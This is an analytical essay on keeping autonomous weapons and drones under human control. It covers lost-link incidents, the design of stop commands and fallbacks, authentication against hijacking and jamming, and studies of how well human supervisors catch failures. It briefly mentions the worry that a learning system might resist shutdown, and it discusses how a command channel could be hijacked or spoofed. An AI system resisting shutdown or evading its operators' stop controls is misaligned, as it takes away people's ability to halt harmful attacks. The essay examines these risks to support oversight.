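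Devitt proposes setting such limits through a formal procedure she calls an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators to rehearse a mission in simulation. They would slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speed up those that take days. The commander would then sign a document setting out what the system is authorised to do while nobody can reach it.

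The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may perform, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, damaged machines and the records needed for a later review. Her less controversial examples include robots searching for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She thinks any autonomous weapon an army considers justified should have such a directive, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

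### When the plan is wrong

Devitt raises the best objection to her own proposal. She reports extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness is complicated and conditions change quickly near the end of life. War is at least as hard to predict. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions for which planning is feasible.

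That works better for a torpedo in an empty stretch of sea than for a munition over a battlefield. Devitt mentions Goose Green, a 1982 Falklands War battle in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. People on the ground can abandon a bad plan, but a machine operating under her directive could not deviate from its authorised actions.

Under Devitt's scheme, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. A mismatch could trigger a halt, but only if the software recognised it. In Devitt's example, someone puts out cardboard wheels to fool a sensor, which is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck, and in that case the machine would report that everything matched the plan.

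Wood's night-time limit has a similar weakness. In peacetime, farmers normally stay off the fields at night, but families fleeing an advancing army may take a tractor then, hoping the darkness will hide them. The same offensive would bring tanks and tractors onto the roads together. An operator with a camera and an abort link could call off a mistaken attack while the munition was still in the air.

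The limits can also fail. The coordinates that sent an AGM-130 towards a Serbian church may have been wrong from the start, and a search area entered with the same mistake would keep a munition over the wrong place. False satellite signals could make a munition miscalculate which side of a boundary it is on. IAI claims that the Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation, but a munition without such protection may be unable to enforce a geographic limit. A software timer can fail too. Wood says that a weapon will switch itself off on time, barring mechanical malfunction.

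In the illustrative case, if a friendly radar unit moves into the search area and brings the number of misleading objects back to its original level, the chance of a wrong attack rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If the 30-minute timer also fails, the chance returns to 83 per cent. Physical limits are more reliable, because a software error can't give a munition a second warhead or keep it flying on an empty battery. An army that can't maintain a link therefore has good reason to choose a munition with 40 minutes of endurance over one with nine hours.

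Wood would probably accept most of this. He assumes that users act in good faith and understand their weapons, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and says that precautions must grow with the distance and time between launch and impact. He acknowledges that circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air. He holds that if the anti-tank weapon in his example destroys a bulldozer despite sensible precautions, its user still had meaningful control.

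That is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it doesn't address how much risk remains. A commander can be fully responsible for an attack that nobody can stop, and that responsibility doesn't make the people on the bulldozer any safer. The comparison with older weapons also has limits. An artillery shell lands within minutes, so the situation has little time to change, and most states have given up anti-personnel mines, partly because they keep killing people after the fighting ends.

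The argument about jamming is decisive against a rule that forbids any attack without a working link, but much weaker against one that requires munitions to have an abort link and restricts what they may do when it is lost. Under the second rule, a munition that lost contact in its last 20 seconds of flight would be allowed to continue towards the vehicle its operator had chosen, but not to look for another. An enemy would still prevent some attacks by jamming the link before the operator had chosen a target. Losing those attacks is easiest to justify for munitions that search for hours over places where civilians or friendly forces may turn up.

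## Drones and boats that stop answering commands

Any military that relies on a radio link to stop its uncrewed systems has to plan for losing that link. Builders usually add an automatic fallback, such as flying home, in case this happens. In three American cases the link, the fallback or both failed. A drone over Afghanistan flew towards a foreign border in 2009 while its crew tried to regain control. An uncrewed helicopter strayed into restricted airspace near Washington in 2010. In 2025 more than a dozen drone boats stopped moving in the water off California, and two later tests there ended in accidents.

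None of these machines attacked anyone. The incidents matter here because in most of them people knew something was wrong and wanted to intervene, but their controls didn't work.

### A Reaper heading for Tajikistan

On the morning of 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north. Harwood adds in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that all efforts to re-establish communication had failed. Neither account lists the commands the crew tried.

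An F-15E fighter fired one Sidewinder missile at the drone. In Harwood's account, the missile made the drone crash into a mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives a different ending, based on a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. The missile knocked out the engine, and the controller then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain. If so, the controller could still choose where the drone crashed after the missile had made a crash inevitable. The Air Force had no reports of anyone hurt on the ground.

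The leaked version also implies that the link came back. The Air Force couldn't have known it would when it sent the fighter. Waiting longer might have saved the drone, but it might also have let an armed American aircraft cross into Tajikistan with nobody in control, so the Air Force had to decide before the drone reached the border.

It is unclear why the automatic fallback didn't turn the Reaper around. The Predator, its smaller predecessor, has a preset emergency route for when it loses its link, and a drone following a sensible route of this kind would not have headed for the border. An Air Force spokesman told Harwood that the service did not speculate about causes and that a board would investigate.

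He also called this the first Reaper crash due to loss of control. Predators have also disappeared after losing contact. One lost contact with its ground station in May 2009 and never came back, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), and nobody found a crash site. Another was flying normally at 13,000 feet in 2017 when its link dropped, and the crew couldn't restore it using the emergency checklist. A U.S. Air Force accident report says that neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area could detect the drone with certainty near its emergency route, and investigators never found the wreckage. When a drone goes silent, its operators need help from radar or another aircraft to tell whether it is flying home, has crashed or has crossed a border.

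### A helicopter near Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter weighing about 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, one was flying a preprogrammed test route in Maryland, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reports. It should then have returned to base and landed by itself, but this "did not happen as planned," a Navy officer told the New York Times, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The helicopter flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.

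The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and brought the helicopter back. It had flown 23 miles without control and was still about 40 miles from Washington. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011), which describes the helicopter as apparently unarmed, puts the uncontrolled flight at roughly 30 minutes, while Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) gives 20. These times imply a speed of 46 to 69 miles an hour, so it could have reached the city in another 35 to 52 minutes. Defense Update reports that the flight alerted the command responsible for North American air defence, and according to IEEE Spectrum the military came close to sending fighters.

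The sources describe the fault differently. FlightGlobal quotes the Navy as blaming a software anomaly for the failure to return. IEEE Spectrum says that a software issue caused the loss of control. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports a combination of software error and user action. These versions could all be true, and if one error broke both the link and the automatic return, the fallback failed in the situation it was meant for. The second ground station worked, which suggests that the helicopter could still receive and carry out commands and that at least part of the trouble lay with the first station.

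The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights afterwards. The incident is still the most encouraging of the three, because the operators had a second way to reach the aircraft and enough empty airspace to try it.

### Boats that stopped, and one that started

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025), reported that more than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. They then drifted, endangering the other vessels in the exercise. Navy personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 the next morning.

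The boats used Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company attributed the towing to a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril's argument that large trials exist to find such problems is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint that the company's representatives had misled the military.

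The fallback worked in May, since the boats stopped their engines. But a stopped boat is still at risk if other boats are moving nearby. During another test in July, a boat stalled unexpectedly, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. In The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat approaches at high speed and seems to continue afterwards. Nobody has said whether an operator tried to stop it. Assuming a speed of 30 knots, it would have covered the last 300 metres in about 20 seconds.

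On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether a person or a technical malfunction caused it. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person. A Reuters source attributes both this accident and the July one to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software.

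Towing had been the remedy in May, but in June it put a man in front of a boat whose engine a stray message could start. Factory technicians avoid this danger by padlocking a machine's power switch before reaching inside. Crews could similarly disconnect a drone boat's starter before attaching a tow line, for instance by pulling a physical key. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels.

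### What a stop command needs

To stop a machine from a distance, an operator needs a working link, an order the machine accepts as genuine, software that carries it out, and a safe state for the machine to enter. The Reaper's crew apparently lacked a working link. The boats in May may still have received messages, but their software would not act on them, and the idle state they entered was hazardous. The boat under tow in June was already in a safe state and left it.

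Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* makes the same point about software "kill switches", which work only if the link survives and the machine still responds to software commands. Ordinary faults alone can make a machine stop responding. Some AI researchers also worry that a learning system might come to resist shutdown because it could not achieve its goal once halted, but no fielded weapon is publicly known to have done so.

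In May 2015 a Reaper stopped responding to its pilot and went into a sharp descending left turn. The *United States Air Force Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes this to a direct or near lightning strike. The drone kept sending warning messages for about four minutes, but the crew could not control it. A month later, fuel leaked and caught fire in the engine compartment of a Predator. According to the U.S. Air Force, the fire damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls, and kept the drone from flying its lost-link route, the automatic fallback for when it loses contact with its crew. The engine then failed completely.

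UNIDIR calls connections of this kind "common mode" and warns that in complex systems they make it hard to tell which component has failed. They also make a backup seem more reliable than it is. If a link, an authentication check and the onboard software each worked 99 times out of 100 when an operator ordered a stop, and they failed independently, about 30 stop orders in a thousand would fail. The table shows what two kinds of backup would add.

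| Way of sending the stop order | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| One radio path | 30 |
| Two radio paths with the same onboard software | 10 |
| Two paths with nothing in common | 1 |

A second radio removes most of the failures in the link and the authentication, but nearly all the remaining 10 failures come from software that both radios share, so adding more radios would not remove them. Preventing the failures in the third row requires something like a separate receiver with its own battery that cuts the fuel supply directly. Such a device is probably easier to fit to a boat than to a helicopter, which needs engine power to land safely.

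The F-15E and the tow boats were, in a sense, independent paths for intervention, because they did not rely on the drones responding to commands. They were also slow and scarce. A fighter can chase one Reaper, but an air force operating hundreds of drones with the same flaw could not send a fighter after each. The overnight tow in May 2025 involved little more than a dozen boats, close to shore and not under fire.

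### When the enemy uses the command channel

Critics of abort links make a serious security argument that a radio that accepts orders from its owner might also accept them from an enemy. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warns that a cyber attack could disable an autonomous weapon or, in the worst case, take control of it. The Defense One article adds that greater autonomy makes a takeover easier. Someone who hijacks a remotely piloted drone has to reproduce the pilot's controls to fly it, whereas someone who hijacks an autonomous one only has to change its general instructions.

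Engineers can make orders very hard to forge. The operator's equipment computes a code from the order, a secret key and a counter, and sends it with the order. The receiver repeats the computation and ignores any order whose code doesn't match. The counter prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded order. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an enemy guessing a thousand times a second would need about 585 million years to try them all. Stealing the key or breaking into the ground station would be easier.

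Authentication also blocks genuine orders sent with the wrong key. A unit that forgets to update its keys could be unable to stop its own weapons. The Patriot battery in the Tornado case had similarly not loaded an identification code.

Designers can also limit which commands the receiver accepts. If it accepts only a command to stop, a hijacker can call off an attack but can't choose new targets. However, the owner can't retarget the weapon in flight either, and that ability may be very useful. Stopping also has to be harmless, which it isn't for a large drone over a town.

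Cryptographic keys do not protect against jamming, since a jammer doesn't need one. Separate satellite and ground links can make jamming harder. To keep some control even when jamming succeeds, designers can allow the weapon to attack only while it keeps receiving coded permission messages, and make it stop when they cease. Suppose the operator's equipment sends one message a second and random interference destroys one in ten. A weapon that stops after five missing messages in a row would stop needlessly in about 3 per cent of one-hour flights. Waiting for ten missing messages reduces this to about one flight in three million, but lets the weapon continue for ten seconds after contact ends. Real interference comes in bursts, such as when a hill or a turning wing blocks the signal, so needless stops would be more common than these figures suggest.

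If a weapon is designed to stop when it loses its signal, an enemy can stop it by jamming. With an ordinary abort link, jamming instead keeps the owner from stopping the weapon. The first risk is clearly worse for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, but not for a munition that searches for hours over villages.

Removing the command channel does not make a weapon secure. UNIDIR lists false signals and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure, and both can affect a weapon that has no abort link. If someone corrupts such a weapon before launch, its owner cannot call it off afterward. The danger of hijacking is therefore a good reason to keep the channel narrow and well protected, rather than to remove it. The Defense One article also proposes keeping people as "human firewalls" against hacking, which works as long as they have a source of information other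 than the hacked computer.

### What the machine does in silence

A machine that loses its control link can rarely determine why. The cause may be a hill, a jammer, a failed ground station or a fire on board. Each calls for a different response, but builders have to choose the machine's response in advance.

| Fallback | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Aircraft with sound navigation and a clear route | Navigation has failed, or friendly defences can't identify the machine |
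| Idle or circle | Empty water or airspace | Other traffic is near, or the fuel runs out |
| Disarm | Weapons whose main hazard is a wrong attack | The people it protects are under attack |
| Self-destruct | Machines over empty ground that an enemy might capture | People are below, or the trigger was false |

An electrical failure that cuts a drone's command link could also disable its transponder. If the drone then flies home, friendly air defences might mistake it for an enemy, as happened to the Tornado. Commanders can reserve a corridor for such returns, but the enemy might discover it.

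Idling suits boats better than aircraft, which have to keep moving to stay up. A drone can circle while its operators look for another ground station, but only until its fuel runs out. Disarming can be combined with idling or circling, and is usually the least harmful first step for a weapon that might attack the wrong target. However, a disarmed machine can still cause damage by crashing into something, and the Fire Scout that headed for Washington weighed more than a ton.

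Self-destruction is the hardest to get right. A device that destroyed a drone at a set boundary would have brought down the Reaper without a fighter. The same device on the Fire Scout would have dropped wreckage on Maryland and destroyed a helicopter that its operators recovered within half an hour. If losing the link were enough to trigger the device, an enemy could destroy a whole fleet with one jammer. Operators could also trigger it by mistake. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays news reports that a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct mechanism, but it calls the headlines sensationalist and doubts that a single button could do this. The story is weak evidence, but it illustrates the risk of putting irreversible commands on a keyboard.

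A staged fallback reduces most of these dangers. A drone could circle for a few minutes, then fly home disarmed, and deliberately crash in a preselected empty area only if it approached a border. Each stage still relies on the drone being able to determine its position.

### Mines that must stop by themselves

Land mines are the oldest weapons that operate without any contact with a person, and states have agreed on numerical standards for some of them. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers "remotely delivered" mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Its technical annex requires at least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

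If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still be live after 120 days. If the self-destruct device only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable 99 per cent of the remaining mines. Together, the two devices can meet the 120-day limit without either one having to work 999 times in a thousand.

The backup is simple because the Protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery, which doesn't require a working clock or software to detect anything. A weakness shared by both devices would leave many more mines live. If a manufacturing defect in one of every 200 mines disabled both the self-destruct device and the backup, about 50 mines would stay live for that reason alone, and ordinary failures would bring the total to around 60 instead of 10.

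The standard allows considerable residual risk. A family that walks into the area in the second week is walking into an active minefield. Deactivated mines still contain explosive, so clearance teams have to treat them as live. For remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles, the Protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

States or armies could write a similar rule for loitering munitions, measured in minutes instead of days. It might require that no more than one in a thousand can still attack ten minutes after losing its link. To be 95 per cent confident of that from trials alone, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is affordable for mines but hardly for drones. Testing two shutoff devices separately, one to a 10 per cent failure limit and the other to 1 per cent, would take about 29 and 299 trials. But separate trials cannot reveal a fault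 that disables both devices at once, so engineers would have to look for such faults in the design.

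## Tests of whether human supervisors catch failures

Even with a perfect radio link, a drone that is attacking the wrong targets will continue until its operator notices and sends a stop order. Combat records rarely show how often operators notice or how long they take. Experiments can measure both, although participants know that their mistakes won't kill anyone. The experiments described here mostly test parts of the supervisor's job, such as responding to an alert, keeping track of many vehicles and deciding when to overrule a computer.

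### Retargeting missiles in a simulator

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) tested 42 Navy participants on a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a bar giving each missile's time to impact and remaining fuel. A second screen had a table of retargeting options and a chat window. The participants monitored the missiles and redirected them when the situation changed, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors. Meanwhile, they received questions in the chat window, such as which missile could reach a given target soonest.

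Cummings measured workload by how long participants took to answer side questions, since busy people take longer to respond. Workload was higher during retargeting than during monitoring. As the scenarios became more complex and participants had more missiles to control, workload rose further and overall performance got worse.

Cummings also found, without looking for it, that many participants answered every chat question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem, though they had been told repeatedly that retargeting came first and chat last. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the system notified them that a missile needed retargeting. Chatty participants tended to score lower on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores. She calls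 this analysis exploratory, and the cause could run the other way if people who found retargeting hard turned to chat because it was easier.

A supervisor can lose the chance to intervene through a ten-second lapse. The F-15E crew that steered its bomb away from a Serbian church had only 12 seconds between the picture clearing and the impact.

The simulation was closer to real operations than most laboratory tasks. The participants came from the Navy, and American ships had used chat as a main means of communication in the Iraq war the year before. But participants received a notification when a missile needed retargeting. Those who chatted heavily responded late even with this notification, which the supervisor of a malfunctioning weapon may not get.

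### How many machines one person can watch

An operator can supervise several drones if each one needs her only occasionally. If a drone needs one minute of attention every 12 minutes, she could in theory look after 12 of them. This assumes that no two drones need her at the same time and that she always knows which one needs her next.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to this kind of calculation. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise the vehicle needs attention. In their simulation of several drones, accounting for these waits lowered the predicted number per operator by up to 67 per cent. A reduction that large would take the 12 drones in the example above down to four. Most of the waiting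 came from operators losing track of the situation.

The researchers also studied management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, much like supervised operation of a weapon. This should free the operator from routine decisions and shorten the queue of drones waiting for her attention. But the time she took to realise that a drone needed her still cut the number she was predicted to manage by 36 per cent, from 12 to about eight. More automation therefore removed some of her work but did not remove the delay in noticing a problem, which is the delay that matters most after a malfunction.

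*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced military operators, reports a more encouraging result. One operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones with suitable automation and tools that indicated each aircraft's condition. But the task was health monitoring, which the researchers regarded as only part of a mission. An operator who does this well may still miss a mechanically sound drone that is about to attack a bus.

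### A measure of the operator's influence

A military can give an operator the last word on every attack and still find that the computer determines nearly every decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once someone knows what the machine recommended:

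Responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y* is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks it. *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains when *Y* is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and her responsibility is zero. Her responsibility is 1 if her decisions are unrelated to the machine's output.

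If a machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules its "target" and "non-target" classifications equally often, the weapon attacks half of the objects and *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If she overrules one classification in ten, the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known is −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 47 per cent.

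| How often the operator overrules the machine | Remaining uncertainty | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 1% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 bit | 100% |

The operator at the top of the table is a nominal supervisor, who has the job but no influence on what happens. The American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons described such a person, saying that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Such a person may still take the blame for a wrong attack.

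Douer and Meyer then calculate how much influence an ideally rational operator would have. This depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from objects that resemble them, which Douer and Meyer express as a sensitivity score. With equal numbers of targets and lookalikes, and a threshold that favours neither answer, a score of 1 means being right 69 per cent of the time, 2 means 84 per cent and 3 means 93 per cent.

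The operator's responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double her own, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. Her responsibility is 40 to 60 per cent when the two are equally good, but 60 to 80 per cent when they are equally poor, because a rational operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

An operator's values can also increase her share of the responsibility. In one case, the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, and her share was normally less than 10 per cent. When her threshold for attacking was more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, her share rose to 40 to 50 per cent. An officer who cares much more about avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did will overrule a very capable machine quite often. In Scharre's terms, she is then acting as a moral agent rather than correcting the machine's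 errors in identifying targets.

The model gives the same result whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only veto it, and Douer and Meyer suggest that people often exaggerate the difference. But their model does not include time, and a gun that fires unless vetoed keeps firing while its operator decides whether to stop it.

### People who trusted a good machine too little

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In two laboratory experiments, participants classified objects with help from automated systems of varying quality. The responsibility that the model predicted correlated strongly with both the participants' actual influence on the decisions and their own ratings of how much they had contributed.

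The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had help from a much better system. They overruled it too often, and so had more influence than they should have had according to the model. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Part of the difference may be that the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their system, whereas the participants had to decide for themselves how far to trust theirs. The experiments used a simple classification task without danger or fatigue, so they don't show which error would be more common in combat.

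Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility counts how often people make a difference, not how much harm they prevent. A high score isn't always good, since an operator who tossed a coin for every decision would score 100 per cent. A low score is also ambiguous. One operator may agree with the machine 999 times out of 1,000 because she never looks, and another because the machine was wrong only once and she caught it. Both score about 1 per cent, although the second may have prevented a massacre.

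### When false halts outweigh the failures caught

To judge whether a supervisor reduces harm, a military has to compare the harm from failures she catches with the cost of correct attacks she wrongly stops. She is worth having if

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that an attack is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong attacks she catches in time, and *H* is now the harm each catch avoids. *f* is the share of correct attacks she halts, and *C* is the average loss from each false halt.

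Suppose each wrong attack kills ten people. The supervisor catches 60 per cent of the wrong attacks but also halts 1 per cent of the correct ones. One in five of these false halts lets an enemy escape who later kills one person, so each false halt leads to 0.2 deaths on average. The table shows the result over 10,000 attacks.

| Wrong attacks | Lives saved by catches | Lives lost to false halts | Balance | False-halt rate at which she breaks even |
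|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 20 | +580 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 20 | +40 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 20 | −14 | 0.3% |

In the middle row, the supervisor makes about 106 halts, 100 of them mistaken, and still saves 40 lives. In the bottom row, she is just as skilled but the weapon is ten times more reliable, and she does more harm than good. To break even, she would have to cut her false halts from 1 in 100 correct attacks to 3 in 1,000. To judge a supervisor, a military therefore has to count both the disasters she averts and the times she stops a weapon that is working properly. None of the combat cases described earlier includes a count of these false halts.

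The bottom row assumes that each failure is a single bad attack. If the fault persists, one halt also prevents the attacks that would have followed. In the first section's example, halting a slow launcher after a minute prevented 13 wrong engagements. If catching a failure in the bottom row saved 130 lives instead of ten, the supervisor would save 78 lives on average and lose 20. A supervisor can therefore be justified even when failures are very rare, if they would otherwise continue and she can stop them early.

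The harm done by a false halt varies even more between weapons. If a loitering munition can break off, circle and attack again, a needless halt may delay the attack by only a minute. At 0.02 lives lost per false halt, the supervisor in the bottom row would save a net four lives. On a ship under missile attack, a false halt might lead to ten deaths. The supervisor in the middle row would then save 60 lives but lose about 1,000. If designers make halts easy to reverse, supervisors can act on weaker suspicions because a false halt does less harm.

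### How strong a suspicion should be

The supervisor can also reduce false halts by demanding stronger evidence. Douer and Meyer use a standard formula from signal detection theory, which describes how to act on ambiguous evidence. Applied to a supervisor looking for wrong attacks, it says that she should halt when what she sees is at least this many times likelier during a wrong attack than during a correct one:

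(1 − *p*) / *p* × *C* / *H*

With one wrong attack in 1,000 and the same costs as before, this is 999 × 0.2 / 10, or about 20. How many wrong attacks she catches then depends on her sensitivity, the score introduced above.

| Supervisor's sensitivity | Wrong attacks caught | Correct attacks halted | Lives saved, on balance, per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.6% | 18 |
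| 3 | 69% | 0.6% | 57 |

A supervisor with a sensitivity of 1 would be right 69 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of wrong and correct attacks. In service, where wrong attacks are rare, she should almost never halt an attack on the basis of what she sees, and she would miss more than 99 per cent of the wrong ones. She could be alert, well motivated and perfectly rational, and still be a supervisor in name only. She needs better information, because telling her to be more suspicious would only add false halts.

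This calculation assumes that the supervisor knows how often the weapon fails. A new flaw or an unfamiliar battlefield can raise the failure rate long before anyone measures the change. If the real rate were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right threshold for evidence would be 2 to 1, and a supervisor who still demanded 20 to 1 would be too reluctant to intervene.

### Danzig and Vuletić on relying on the operator

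Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Breaking Defense in *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* that designers should recognise "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think". Ship captains and missile defenders mostly learn about the enemy from screens showing data that computers have already combined and interpreted, so an operator with no other source of information can't independently check the computers' output.

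Breaking Defense gives the example of software that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. An operator who sees only the label "rocket launcher" has no basis for questioning it. In another example, software attributes a cyber attack on the American power grid to Russia when it came from North Korea. A person still decides whether to retaliate, but is considering the wrong country.

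Douer and Meyer's model favours the operator by assuming that she and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features of the same object, such as its appearance and its radar emissions. Danzig's argument undermines that assumption. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion can add almost nothing, however sharp she is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, saw only a symbol. The argument is weaker when the operator has her own source of information, like the crew over Kosovo, who could see the church for themselves.

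He wants designers to plan for error by building in off switches and having outside teams look for weaknesses. One model is Stuxnet, the computer worm built to sabotage Iranian nuclear equipment, which would shut itself down after a certain time. But he points out that armies cannot rehearse everything an enemy will do. Designers will miss some of the same surprises that operators struggle with, so a timed shutdown works better alongside an operator than in place of one.

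Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that the problem lies in the organisation around the operator. He divides control into three parts. The first is the authority to override the machine at a particular moment. The second is accountability, so that the people who answer for a decision are those who influenced it. The third is interpretive capacity, an organisation's ability to question what its software recommends. He argues that militaries often provide the first and neglect the other two.

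Suppose intelligence software classifies ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. The classification appears on shared displays at several levels of command, and people begin to plan around it before anyone has considered other explanations. A commander who later reviews a strike recommendation may check only that everyone followed the procedure. He can override the recommendation, but anyone he asks for a second opinion has seen the same classification.

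Vuletić also thinks militaries should sometimes deliberately slow their decisions, because fast automated systems can spread an error before anyone understands it. His paper contains no data, so it can't show how much an organisation would gain from following his advice. The Patriot cases partly support that advice. Commanders outside the battery stopped further launches after the Tornado loss, and the British inquiry thought a short delay would probably have prevented the loss. But a ship's crew with 20 seconds to stop eight missiles has little time to deliberate, so officers have to do so beforehand, when they decide under which conditions to switch the gun to automatic.

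### Letting people back into the loop

Jensen, the legal scholar who argued that the law doesn't require humans to make the precautionary judgements in an attack, still wants them to be able to intervene. He and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, expect states to field fully autonomous weapons. In *Reentering the Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, they propose that these weapons have "reentry" pathways that let commanders take back control when something happens that the software can't handle.

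They think people hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right and will doubt themselves more as it improves, so armies would have to actively encourage intervention. They think no one can hold a commander responsible for a malfunctioning weapon that he cannot turn off, so the ability to intervene also preserves the basis for his responsibility. Wood would disagree, because he thinks a commander can exercise control entirely through limits set before launch.

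The third problem is who should answer for a mistaken override. Jensen and Sharp would not penalise someone whose decision was justifiable in the circumstances, whatever its result. But they also want a way to punish people who wrongly keep a system from performing properly. This will work only if investigators are very strict about not penalising justifiable decisions. In the illustrative case with one wrong attack in 1,000, about 94 per cent of the supervisor's halts were mistakes, yet she was still saving lives. If the army punished her for each bad result, she would soon learn not to intervene.

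Investigators should also ask whether an operator who let a wrong attack proceed had good reason to stop it. If operators can be punished only for intervening, their safest choice is to do nothing. But investigators could also unfairly blame an operator for not intervening, as Hawley's complaint of hindsight bias in the F/A-18 case shows.

### Displays, training and workload

Better displays address the problem in the sensitivity table most directly, because they help a supervisor tell a wrong attack from a correct one. In the illustration, raising the supervisor's sensitivity from 1 to 2 increased the share of wrong attacks she caught from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent. A weapon's display might show the camera image beside the software's label, or list any sensors whose readings conflict with that label.

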